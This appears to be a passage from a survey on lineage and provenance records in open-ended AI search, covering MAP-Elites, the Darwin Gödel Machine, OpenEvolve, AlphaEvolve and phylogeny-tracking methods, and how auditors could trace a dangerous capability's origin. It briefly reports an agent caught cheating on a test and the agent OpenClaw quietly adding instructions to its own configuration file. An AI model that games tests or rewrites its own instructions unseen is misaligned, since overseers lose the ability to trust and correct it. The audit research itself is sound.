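# Lineage records in open-ended search and the audit of how a dangerous capability was acquired

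## What is a lineage record, and what would an auditor ask of it?

A lineage record lists, for each solution a search has produced, the earlier solution or solutions it came from and whatever the system logged about the change. Such records come from programs that keep their earlier attempts and build new ones from them, which now include AI agents that rewrite their own code. If the latest version of such an agent turns out to have a dangerous capability that nobody intended, the lineage record is the obvious place to look for how it arose. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor could learn from it.

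### Open-ended search and MAP-Elites

An explorer is a system that searches by generating, testing and keeping new solutions, agents or behaviours. Some explorers are open-ended, meaning roughly that they go on producing new things without a final target. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this exact by bringing in an observer, who watches what the system produces and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the product at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ that is harder to predict:

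E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing random static isn't novel, because the observer soon learns the distribution of the noise, and after that the static gets no harder to predict. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, what it shows isn't learnable, because seeing the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

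Learnability helps an auditor. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, a system that evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that must cross them. Each mutation is small, so a terrain's past lineage is a good guide to its current features. Novelty makes the auditor's work harder, because it guarantees that the system will keep producing things that are hard to predict from the history so far.

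The simplest explorers with an archive (a store of earlier solutions from which the explorer picks its starting points) belong to quality-diversity search. As Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, describe it, a quality-diversity algorithm returns a large collection of good solutions, typically a few thousand, that differ in features the user has chosen. One of the most used is MAP-Elites, and Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out how it works. Say that the user wants fast robots and is curious how speed varies with height and weight. The user cuts height and weight into intervals, which gives a grid with one cell for "tall and light", another for "short and heavy", and so on. The program places a batch of random designs in the grid and then repeats a short loop:

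1. Pick a filled cell at random and take the design in it.
2. Make a copy with random changes (mutation), or mix the design with another stored one (crossover).
3. Test the new design and measure its speed, height and weight.
4. Find the cell that matches the measured height and weight.
5. If the cell is empty, put the new design there. If it already has an occupant, keep the faster of the two and discard the other.

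A slow robot can stay in this grid for the whole run if no other robot of its height and weight is faster. It can also become a parent at any time, because the program picks cells without regard to speed. The loop runs without tracking each design's parent, so a lineage record exists only if the programmer adds one.

### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is an intermediate solution from which the search later built another one, whether or not it scored well. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues illustrate the idea with a six-legged robot. A gait that turns the robot to the right is useless for walking forward, so a search that selected only for forward walking would discard it. MAP-Elites keeps it in the cell for right turns, and a later variation on it may walk forward very well.

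To see how far such detours go, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks on a 512 by 512 grid and checked where the parents of the surviving networks had been. Most parents came from the same part of the grid as their offspring, and none of the sampled networks had a parent more than halfway across it. But the full ancestries of four randomly chosen networks ran through many different regions, so looking only at the immediate parent can be quite misleading about where a solution came from. Four ancestries is a small sample, and the paper was a preliminary draft. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) repeated the exercise with modular robots over many runs, and again the ancestors of the final designs were spread widely over the search space. These ancestors also generally performed well, so a stepping stone need not be a bad solution.

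The best-known cases come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures. A visitor chose a picture, picked among mutated copies of it, and after some rounds published the result for others to continue from. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding from a picture of an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces another favourite, the Skull, through 74 generations. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and users picked them because they liked them. Stanley generalized this in a set of workshop slides, writing that stepping stones "almost never resemble the final product".

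That rule may hold less well when AI models do the choosing. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take in both images and text, in place of the visitors, and compared the results with the ancestry of 9,758 pictures published by humans. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car, while in one of the models' lineages, an abstract bird became a car seat, then a dashboard, then a hood ornament, then a car. Somebody watching the models' sequence might have guessed that it would lead to a car. However, these two lineages were hand-picked, and pictures are very different from software.

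The same pattern of detours appears in software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the working versions in an archive. On one benchmark, the best version's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents. A search that always continued from the best version so far would have abandoned that route.

### The vocabulary of descent

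A hypothetical coding agent has six versions. The developers wrote version A. The explorer edited A in two ways, which gave B and C. C scores better than A and has no descendants. B scores a little worse than A, but the explorer picked it anyway and edited it into D. D has two children, E and F, and E scores best of all.

The lineage record of this search has five links (A to B, A to C, B to D, D to E, D to F), plus the logged edit and test results for each. A line of descent is the chain of ancestors from the first solution to a chosen later one, so E's is A, B, D, E. The phylogeny is the full branching tree, including C, which has no descendants. D is the last common ancestor of E and F. If the explorer uses crossover, a version can have two parents, and the tree becomes a network in which branches rejoin.

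These words come from biology by way of artificial life, where researchers evolve populations of simple programs. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011) traced the fittest of 300 simulated organisms back through 50,000 generations to recover its history mutation by mutation. One line was enough because all 300 organisms competed in a single niche, and their lines, traced backward, merged into one within roughly the last thousand generations. An archive such as the MAP-Elites grid has many niches and can preserve distant branches side by side, so an auditor who follows a single line of descent may miss much of the search's history.

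A lineage record is also different from an activity log. Provenance is information on where an item came from and which inputs and processes produced it, and most AI agents already log some of it, including prompts, replies, tool calls and times. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that a list of calls is not enough. They define lineage as a graph of parents and children in which each link represents the operation that produced the child. One of their examples is an evolutionary search whose scores rise while its population narrows to near-copies of one trick that exploits a quirk in the benchmark. Each model call in that search could look normal, because the problem shows only in which candidates descend from which, and with what scores.

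### Dangerous capabilities, and acquiring one

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives skills in deception, cyber offence and weapons design as examples of dangerous capabilities, and warns that developers could produce them unintentionally. AI companies have since written such lists into their safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies and finds that they use thresholds, the levels at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new protections. A capability can be dangerous whatever the system is inclined to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model that obediently helps a malicious user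 is dangerous without being misaligned.

An auditor needs a test and a pass mark to say when a system acquired a capability. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a probe, a test that gives the same result each time and is not used in the explorer's own scoring. With such a probe, a line of descent acquires the capability at the version that passes when its parent fails. But if B succeeds at some attack in 5% of attempts, D in 30% and E in 60%, the point of acquisition depends on where the auditor sets the pass mark. A version may also fail only because the tester did not find the right way to ask. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability, and developers often discover unexpected ones only after deployment.

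A system can also acquire a capability while the model inside it stays the same. The harness is the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory, workflow and evaluation, and *Safety Cases* (2024) warns that improvements to it could turn a harmless system into a dangerous one after its release. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of harness changes on an ordinary skill, solving software problems. Their explorer changed only the harness, and the share of problems that the agent solved on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. They then put other models into the first and the best harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% with the first and 59.5% with the best, while o3-mini scored 23% and 33%. The same edits raised the score by about 40 points with one model and 10 with the other, so an auditor needs to know which model each version ran on as well as its code.

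### Five audit questions

In the example of the six versions, an auditor finds that E can break into a password-protected server and that A cannot. B's edit let the agent keep a program running and type into it over many turns. D's edit made the agent retry failed commands with systematic variations. The auditor will want to know five things.

- When did the capability appear? The auditor runs the probe on A, B, D and E, and D turns out to be the first to pass. If the record has dates, the auditor can also work out for how long people had been using a version with the capability.
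- Which change introduced it? On this evidence, the edit that turned B into D. That edit may bundle a dozen separate changes, and where agents copy code from one another, as in the systems that *Origin Attribution* deals with, the decisive function may have come from another agent altogether.
- Which earlier steps made it likely? B's edit is the obvious suspect, since systematic retries are not much use to an agent that cannot hold a session open. But the links show only that B came before D. To find out whether B mattered, one would have to know what the explorer tends to produce when it starts from A or C.
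- Could anyone have noticed? The explorer scored its versions on coding tasks, and D got into the archive as a decent coder. Whether a person could have spotted the danger depends on what else the system logged and whether anybody read it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, mention a report about the agent OpenClaw, which set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. It took two weeks for anyone to notice the change in its behaviour.
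- What else inherited it? Probably F, although an edit can remove a capability as well as add one, so F needs its own test. C may have arrived at the same capability independently, and no link in the record would point there.

The last of these determines what the developers must withdraw or repair, and current practice handles it poorly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found some treatment of provenance in 153 of 435 works, mostly static logs. Deletion and rollback instead require links that one can follow forwards from a bad item to everything built on it.

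Yin and colleagues draw up a comparable list of questions for scientific agents and match each to the data it requires. Tracing where a result came from requires its parents and the operation that produced it. Identifying who or what accepted it requires the evaluator's identity and the threshold it applied. Finding out what the search threw away requires a log of rejections. They want these kept separate because a program can descend from a strong parent and still owe its reported score to an unreliable test.

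### The dispute over traceability

Zhang and colleagues count their archive among the system's safeguards, along with sandboxing and time limits. They write that it provides a "traceable lineage of modifications for review", and their ethics statement describes a "complete, auditable lineage" of code changes and evaluations that makes rollback and later analysis possible. A reviewer can follow the changes because they are edits to a readable Python codebase and each new agent has a known parent. The researchers also undertake to publish the whole archive, with the prompts and settings behind each edit. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, adds that the lineage has already helped its researchers catch an agent cheating on a test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated self-modification could make the agents' internal logic too complicated for people to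 understand, even if they can see each edit clearly.

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI reduces traceability. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, and their main concern is the novelty it includes. An open-ended system has no fixed objective that would explain why it went one way rather than another. Small differences at the start, or in an intermediate product, can cascade until two runs have little in common. Recreating the system as it was on a given day would require its internal state and the feedback it was getting from its environment, and both are hard to recover. Finally, the normal way to find out whether a step mattered is to change it and compare the outcomes. In an open-ended system, the change sets off further changes, which mix with the novelty the search would have produced anyway, so the comparison is no longer informative.

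This is a position paper, and its case is mostly reasoning. The closest thing to an experimental test comes from Woolley and Stanley, who tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with the same algorithm and image encoding. The search never reproduced the more complex images, and it reproduced the simpler ones with much larger networks than the originals. This gives Sheth and colleagues some support, but perhaps less than it seems. Woolley and Stanley replaced the human visitors with a program that selected for likeness to the target, and they blame the failure on having a target at all. They did not restart the search from one of the Skull's stored ancestors and let people choose freely again.

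Both groups want audits, and Sheth and colleagues call on policymakers to require them for sufficiently capable open-ended systems. Their argument is consistent with an archive showing that B is the parent of D. But they doubt that anyone could establish that, without B, the explorer would not have reached the same capability by another route.

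## What do archives record, and what do they lose?

An explorer keeps an archive to supply good starting points for its next attempts, and choosing one doesn't require a record of where it came from. The basic MAP-Elites loop doesn't record a solution's parents, and it discards many of its ancestors.

### A surviving child with no visible parent

A simple MAP-Elites grid might have three cells, for short, medium and tall robots. The program starts with two random robots, R1 and R2, and then makes three more.

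| Step | New robot | Parent | Cell | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | R1 | none | short | 3 | fills an empty cell |
| Start | R2 | none | tall | 5 | fills an empty cell |
| 1 | R3 | R1 | medium | 4 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | R4 | R3 | short | 6 | replaces R1 |
| 3 | R5 | R2 | medium | 7 | replaces R3 |

The final grid holds R4, R5 and R2, but none of R4's ancestors. R4 replaced its grandparent, R1, and R5, which descends from the other random start, replaced R4's parent, R3. R5 did not exist when the program made R4, and the two have no common ancestor, but somebody who had only the grid might guess that R4 came from its neighbour R5.

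Writing each robot's parent next to it in the grid helps only a little. R4's entry would list R3, but R3's entry, which listed R1, disappeared with R3. To keep the whole line, the program has to add every new robot to a separate log that nothing overwrites. This log grows with the number of robots tested, while the grid stays the same size, so very large searches need a way to prune the log.

A missing ancestor can also lead an auditor to a wrong answer. In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the researchers examined 135 cases in which an unsafe behaviour had spread from one agent to another, and removed the archive of the agent where it began. Their tracing method then attributed the behaviour to a different agent in 128 cases and reported no outside source in the other seven.

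### Genealogies of modular robots

*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* shows what the full ancestry adds to the final collection of robots. Each robot was a tree of up to 20 rigid or jointed modules, scored by the distance it covered in a 20-second simulation. The researchers compared three algorithms. One selected for distance alone, another selected for both distance and an unusual body, and the third was MAP-Elites, with a grid defined by the numbers of rigid modules and joints. Each algorithm ran 30 times and tested 100,000 robots per run. The program sometimes used crossover, which swaps branches between two robots.

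The researchers counted all the ancestors of every robot in the final populations. They then placed each robot's ancestors in the grid, counted the cells they covered, and added up their scores. They also measured each robot's age, the number of tests since it first appeared.

The search for distance alone produced robots with by far the most ancestors, because it replaced its population every generation, but those ancestors had similar bodies. The MAP-Elites robots had fewer ancestors, but these were spread over much more of the grid. The algorithm that rewarded unusual bodies produced quite diverse final populations, yet the ancestors of any one robot covered few body types, so an auditor can't take a varied archive as evidence that its members evolved by varied routes.

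The researchers also used the ancestors' coverage and total score to predict the best distance, and their linear model had an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). This probably overstates the relationship, since all these quantities rise during a run. The model also accounted poorly for the differences between the algorithms, which were much larger in ancestry than in distance. And an auditor can't use a correlation over whole ancestries to determine whether any particular ancestor mattered.

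This version of MAP-Elites chose parents by a "curiosity" score, which rose by 1 whenever a robot's child entered the grid and fell by 0.5 whenever a child failed to. This matters for what to log, because a failed child affected which robots reproduced later even though it left no entry in the grid.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores much more than a grid does. It never overwrites an agent that it has admitted, and it keeps the parent links, the code differences and the evaluation logs. It starts with one simple agent, a language model that can run shell commands and edit files. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it then made 80 new agents by repeating five steps:

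1. *Choose a parent.* The program draws an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. *Diagnose it.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, the benchmark's private tests and the test results. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
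3. *Edit.* The parent receives the request and changes a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. *Test.* The child tries 10 coding tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. On the SWE-bench benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
5. *Admit or drop.* The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. The program discards all others.

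The first step uses a formula. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n children that can still edit code, its weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no working children has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely. No agent's chance ever falls to zero, except that the program skips agents with a perfect score.

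The last step makes sense for the search because an agent that can't edit code can't produce children. But on SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, so about 39 of the 80 never entered the archive. If the explorer tried to improve B ten times, and nine attempts broke the agent while the tenth produced D, the archive would show one attempt and one success. A dropped agent may also have had the dangerous capability, since an agent can lose the ability to edit a codebase and still run commands.

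Some of this may be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues' code repository links to a folder with all the model outputs from the paper's experiments, which could contain traces of the dropped agents. Repeating the search is a poor substitute because a new run would produce different agents, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 at the time.

The difference between B's code and D's code shows what changed, but the idea for the change came from the diagnosis step and depended on which failed task o1 read. o1 also saw the private tests, so answers could have leaked into the agents. The researchers checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of memorized tests. Checking this independently requires the diagnosis prompts as well as the code.

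A history of the archive's membership doesn't record lineage. The documentation page *experiment logs*, written for a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes a file that gains one line after every generation, listing all the versions then in the archive. An auditor can use this file to rebuild the archive as it stood at any point in the run. But a line listing versions 1, 2 and 3 would look the same whether 3 came from 1 or from 2, so the auditor has to get the parent links from another source.

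### Other programs in the prompt

When a language model revises a program, its prompt often contains other programs besides the parent. OpenEvolve, an open-source system that combines MAP-Elites with language models, adds programs from its archive to the prompt as examples. *Origin Attribution* reports that its OpenEvolve runs were set to add three top programs and two diverse ones. A lineage record that names only the parent therefore omits five possible influences on every child in those runs.

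Suppose the parent gives up after a failed command, one of the diverse programs retries with variations, and the child retries too. An auditor who compares parent and child will conclude that the model invented the retries in this edit, when it may have copied them from the diverse program. The original would then be on another branch, perhaps with many descendants that nobody thinks to test.

These omissions add up along a line of descent. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs from four systems, including OpenEvolve. The line from the starting program to the best one had a median depth of 6 on mathematical tasks and 4 on programming contests. With five extra programs at every edit, a line of six edits would have up to 30 unrecorded influences, though some programs would presumably repeat. OpenEvolve also feeds error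 messages back into later prompts, so a program that crashed can still affect later ones.

The model may not have used all five programs in the prompt. For evidence of whether a particular program influenced the edit, an auditor would need to compare the code or repeat the edit without that program.

### What other systems log

Pelleriti and colleagues studied four systems that log such different things that they had to build a common format to compare them. They excluded any run they could not rerun with its original evaluator, so the records in their collection are probably better than is typical.

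Even in this collection, rejected programs are scarce. Only 1,708 of its 10,672 programs are rejects, and all of them come from one system, GEPA, where they make up 80% of the programs. OpenEvolve, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve have no rejects on record. ShinkaEvolve, at least, likely rejects programs without recording them, because it is designed to turn down programs that are too similar to earlier ones. An auditor who assumed it had no rejects would badly overestimate how often its attempts succeed.

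AlphaEvolve is Google's commercial counterpart, which customers use over the internet. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the service tracks each program's parents and logs the full source code and scores of every program it generates. But the reference's sample responses have no field for a parent, a prompt or a random seed, so Google may hold a good lineage record that its customers can't easily retrieve.

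It is also hard to tell which model wrote an individual program. A customer can combine two models in one experiment, for example with one writing 90% of the programs and the other 10%. The service stores this mix with the experiment, but a program's documented fields don't include the model that wrote it. If a customer chose no model before June 30, 2026, the experiment's model field is empty, but Google Cloud's published list of default models by date fills that gap.

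The evaluator poses the opposite problem, because it runs on the customer's machines. Google receives its scores and short comments, but the customer has the code that produced them. A complete audit would need records from both Google and the customer.

AlphaEvolve's safety filter causes the most awkward loss for a safety audit. When the filter catches a candidate, the service silently drops it, and the customer's program gets only an empty queue. Google Cloud advises customers to avoid this by removing security-sensitive phrases from the problem description and shortening raw error messages before sending them back. This is practical advice for someone whose experiment has stalled, but an auditor looking for the first signs of a dangerous capability would want to know what the filter caught, and shortened error messages leave less to search.

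### Provenance graphs

A link from one parent to one child can't represent an edit that drew on six programs. Provenance researchers have a richer kind of graph for this. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes standards for the web, issued a general model called PROV in 2013, with three types of node:

- An *entity* is a thing, such as a program, a prompt or a test score.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as an edit or a test run. It uses some entities and generates others.
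- An *agent* is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity. This can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

In the six-version example, the plain lineage record has a single link from B to D. PROV gives the edit its own node. The edit uses B's code, the prompt and every other program in the prompt, and it generates D's code. Other links connect the edit to the model that wrote it and to the developers who ran the explorer. Testing D is a separate activity that uses D's code and a particular version of the evaluator, and generates a score. An activity can use any number of entities, so PROV can record all five of OpenEvolve's additional programs.

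*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that applies such graphs to AI agents. It stresses the difference between influence and support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance, so it is hard to say how well current tools would do on a complete case.

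Database researchers draw a different distinction, between where-provenance and why-provenance. Suppose a query lists all employees in departments that are over budget, and the name Ada appears. The where-provenance of "Ada" is the cell in the employee table that the database copied the name from. The why-provenance is the set of rows that together put the name on the list. It includes both Ada's row and the row for her department, even though nothing from the department's row appears in the result.

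For an explorer, the where-provenance of D's retry function is whatever text the model copied it from. An auditor needs to know that source to find other versions with the same function. The why-provenance of D's place in the archive includes the evaluator and the tests that D passed, which left no trace in D's code. The analogy is imperfect. Language models paraphrase, whereas databases copy values exactly, so identifying the where-provenance of generated code will often require judgement.

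### The fields an audit needs

The graph determines which fields an archive must record. For each edit, these are the inputs, the instructions, the model and random seed that produced the text, and the resulting change. For each test, they are the evaluator, the environment and the verdict, even if it is a rejection. The table lists the audit questions most affected when each field is missing.

| Field | Audit question that fails without it | Why |
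|---|---|---|
| All inputs to the edit | What else inherited the capability? | Code copied from another branch looks like a new invention, so nobody tests that branch. |
| The change, with the full code before and after | When did it appear, and which change introduced it? | The auditor can't run the probe on old versions or compare them. |
| Prompt, including feedback | Could anyone have noticed? | The request may have asked for the dangerous function outright. |
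| Model version | Which change introduced it? | A new model may have brought the capability while the code made no difference. |
| Random seed and sampling settings | Which earlier steps made it likely? | The auditor can't separate chance in the search from the effect of a step. |
| Evaluator version and tasks used | Could anyone have noticed? | A jump in the score may come from a changed test, and a warning sign may be missing because nobody tested for it. |
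| Environment (packages, permissions, network access) | When did it appear? | An old version may fail the probe today only because a package it relied on is gone. |
| Rejected candidates | Which earlier steps made it likely? | Without the failures, there is no success rate to compare between ancestors. |

Pelleriti and colleagues arrived at a similar list by including only items that at least one of their analyses required. Their format stores runs, programs, evaluations, parent links, all of the model's input, and whatever is needed to rerun a program. The random seed is the main item in the table above that their list doesn't mention.

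An archive should record the model version separately for each activity. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents while they edited themselves and o3-mini powered them during the tests, so a single "model" field would be wrong for one of the two activities.

The random seed is more useful in some systems than in others. OpenEvolve seeds the model, the archive and the evaluation with 42 by default. But when the model runs on another company's servers, the same seed may not produce the same text, and the company may have retired the model by the time of the audit.

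The saved prompt doesn't make up for a missing program either. Pelleriti and colleagues took the saved prompts from 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and sent each one to a model again ten times. The replays nearly always produced a working program and recovered a median of 76% of the original score, but they almost never reproduced the original program. These results are useful for judging likelihood, since they suggest that the prompt made a good result probable. But an auditor who wants to test whether a particular version could break into a server needs that version's code.

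Full code for every ancestor also matters because explorers restore code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines an edit added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five iterations before. The latest edit that added a suspicious line may therefore have restored it rather than introduced it, so an auditor who has only the most recent versions can date a capability too late.

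## How can ancestry be tracked in very large searches?

A search that makes only 80 agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, can store every version with its prompts and test results. Artificial-life simulations can produce millions of agents per second, so even the parent links, the smallest part of the record, soon fill the available memory. The people who run these simulations have had to choose which links to keep, and more recently have found a way to estimate the links they did not store.

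### Direct tracking and pruning

In direct tracking, the program records every birth in one central tree by adding an entry for the new solution and linking it to the parent's entry. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) shows that each addition takes the same short time however big the tree is. But the program never removes entries, and common simulations add about 200 million a day.

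Most programs therefore prune the tree by deleting branches that have died out. Each entry stores the number of its children whose lines are still alive. When the search drops a solution, the program marks its entry as dead. If that entry's count is zero, the program deletes it and lowers the parent's count by one. If the parent is also dead and its count is now zero, the program deletes it too, and so on up the line.

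Suppose the explorer in the six-version example has room for only two versions and keeps E and F. C has no children, so its entry is deleted as soon as the explorer drops it, and A's counter falls from two to one. A, B and D stay in the tree because E and F descend from them.

Pruning saves a lot of memory because lines of descent tend to merge quickly when traced backwards. The pruned tree grows roughly with the number of living solutions plus the number of generations, while the full tree grows with their product. For 100,000 solutions over a million generations, the pruned tree might have a few million entries instead of 100 billion. The saving is smaller if the search protects old branches, as quality-diversity archives do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, pruning would remove only rejected solutions.

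Moreno and colleagues write that pruning adds no uncertainty to later analyses. This is true for the ancestry of the survivors, but an auditor also needs the dead branches:

- Failed attempts rarely have descendants, so pruning removes them and inflates the success rate.
- Near misses disappear in the same way. A version that got halfway through an attack would have been a warning.
- Independent origins can vanish too. If C had also learned to break into servers before it died out, the pruned tree would show one origin instead of two, and the capability would look more like a fluke.

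A branch that died out in the search may also survive elsewhere, if somebody copied C before the explorer dropped it.

### Phylotrack

Researchers used to write their own tracking code for each simulation. *Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodruigez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) describes a free library that adds direct tracking to any simulation in C++ or Python. The simulation registers its founders, and Phylotrack gives each an ID. At every birth, the simulation passes on the parent's ID and the child's traits. The child gets the parent's ID if their traits match and a new ID otherwise. At every death, Phylotrack deletes the entry for that ID if nothing alive carries the ID or descends from it. This pruning is on by default, but the user can turn it off.

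The user also decides which traits to group solutions by. Grouping by traits saves memory, but it can hide what an auditor is looking for. If a user grouped coding agents by benchmark score, a child with the same score as its parent would share the parent's entry, even if its edit had added a dangerous function. Grouping by exact code avoids this.

Dolson and colleagues measured speed and memory use with agents that each consisted of a single number. With 100,000 agents alive at a time and pruning on, the simulation handled 67,000 births a second and used at most 296 MiB of memory over 40 generations, which is little for a modern laptop. Searches with coding agents need far fewer entries, so their developers can leave pruning off and keep a record of every failure.

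Phylotrack's more important limitation for these systems is that it allows only one parent per entry, which rules out crossover and edits with several source programs.

### Many processors

Very large simulations spread their populations over many processors, and solutions migrate between them. If every processor reports to one central tree, the traffic grows with the number of processors. A child's record may also arrive before its parent's. The program can put the child's record on a waiting list, but pruning is harder. If B looks childless only because the record of its child D is still on its way, the program will delete B and leave D without a known ancestor. To prevent this, all the processors have to synchronize before each round of pruning, which slows the simulation.

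Each processor could keep its own ancestry records, and someone could join them after the run. That works if there is enough disk space. If there isn't, the processors must prune their records during the run, and whenever a lineage dies out, a notice has to go back through every processor that the lineage passed through.

Lost data is a more serious problem. In a big enough machine, some messages will get lost, and a single missing message can cut a large part of the tree off from the rest. Moreno and colleagues see no clear way for direct tracking to recover from this.

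### Hereditary stratigraphy

Biologists have no birth records for wild bacteria, but they can estimate relatedness by comparing DNA. *Hereditary Stratigraphy* (Moreno, Dolson and Ofria) gives digital organisms an artificial stretch of DNA designed for this purpose. The name comes from geology, where layers of rock record the order of past events.

Each solution carries a column of random tags. A new solution copies its parent's column and adds one random tag at the end. Two solutions therefore have identical tags up to their last common ancestor and independent tags after it. The first mismatch, starting from the oldest tag, shows when their lines split.

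With 8-bit tags, each tag is a number from 0 to 255. Two solutions, X and Y, might have these columns:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 83 | 17 | 204 | 66 | 9 | 122 |
| Y | 83 | 17 | 204 | 151 | 240 | 122 |

The first mismatch is in generation 3, so the last common ancestor lived in generation 2 at the latest. The lines had already split by generation 5, so the matching tags there are a coincidence.

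The match in generation 2 could also be a coincidence. Two unrelated b-bit tags match with probability 2^(−b), which for 8 bits is 1/256, or about 0.4%. If the last common ancestor had lived in generation 1, this would have been the probability that X and Y matched in generation 2. If it had lived in generation 0, they would have had to match by chance twice in a row, which has a probability of 1/65,536. In general, k pairs of unrelated tags all match with probability 2^(−bk). With 1-bit tags, it takes five matches in a row to bring the probability below 5%.

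A mismatch between tags proves that two lines have split, provided that neither column is corrupted, but a match only makes common ancestry likely. Errors from chance matches always make solutions look more closely related than they are. With b-bit tags, chance matches push the estimated split later by an average of 1/(2^b − 1) tags, which is one tag for 1-bit tags and 1/255 of a tag for 8-bit tags. Researchers can subtract this bias from an average over many pairs, but they can't tell which individual pairs are wrong.

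A program builds a whole tree by adding the columns one at a time. Each new column follows the existing branches as long as its tags match, and starts a new branch where they stop matching.

### Thinning the column

After a million generations, a full column of 8-bit tags would take up a megabyte in every solution. The program therefore deletes some tags as it runs, which makes it harder to date common ancestors precisely. If only the tags from generations 0, 400 and 800 are left, and two columns match at 400 and differ at 800, their last common ancestor could have lived anywhere from generation 400 to 799.

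All solutions follow the same deletion rule, so their remaining tags come from comparable generations. The rule also allows a tag's generation to be calculated from its position in the column, so there is no need to store a date with every tag.

A sensible rule keeps more of the recent tags than of the older ones. Ignoring chance matches, Moreno and colleagues calculate that 85 tags are enough to date any split in a million-generation history to within 10% of how long ago it happened, and 177 are enough for a trillion generations. Dating splits to within 1% takes 184 tags for a million generations and 396 for a trillion.

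Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models*, compared this "tilted" rule with a "steady" one that spaces the tags evenly. With 256 one-bit tags and a billion generations, the tilted rule dates a split to within about 13% of its age, and the steady rule to within about 1% of the whole history. For a split 1,000 generations ago, the margin is about 130 generations with the tilted rule and 10 million with the steady one. The tilted rule usually gave better trees, but the steady rule sometimes did better when many old branches survived. They recommend a mixture of the two when it isn't clear which case applies, and a mixture probably suits archives that preserve old branches.

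They also tested whether to divide 256 bits into 256 one-bit tags or 32 eight-bit tags. The guide recommends the one-bit tags, which got more branchings right. But the one-bit tags also got some branchings wrong, whereas the eight-bit tags got almost none wrong and left more unresolved. An auditor may well prefer the eight-bit tags, since an unresolved branching is a known gap, while a wrong one could send the investigation to the wrong branch.

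### Accuracy and speed

In 2022, Moreno and colleagues rebuilt ancestry trees that were already known from other simulations. With 64 bits per solution, the rebuilt trees contained between 48% and 86% of the information in the real ones, depending on how the simulation selected parents.

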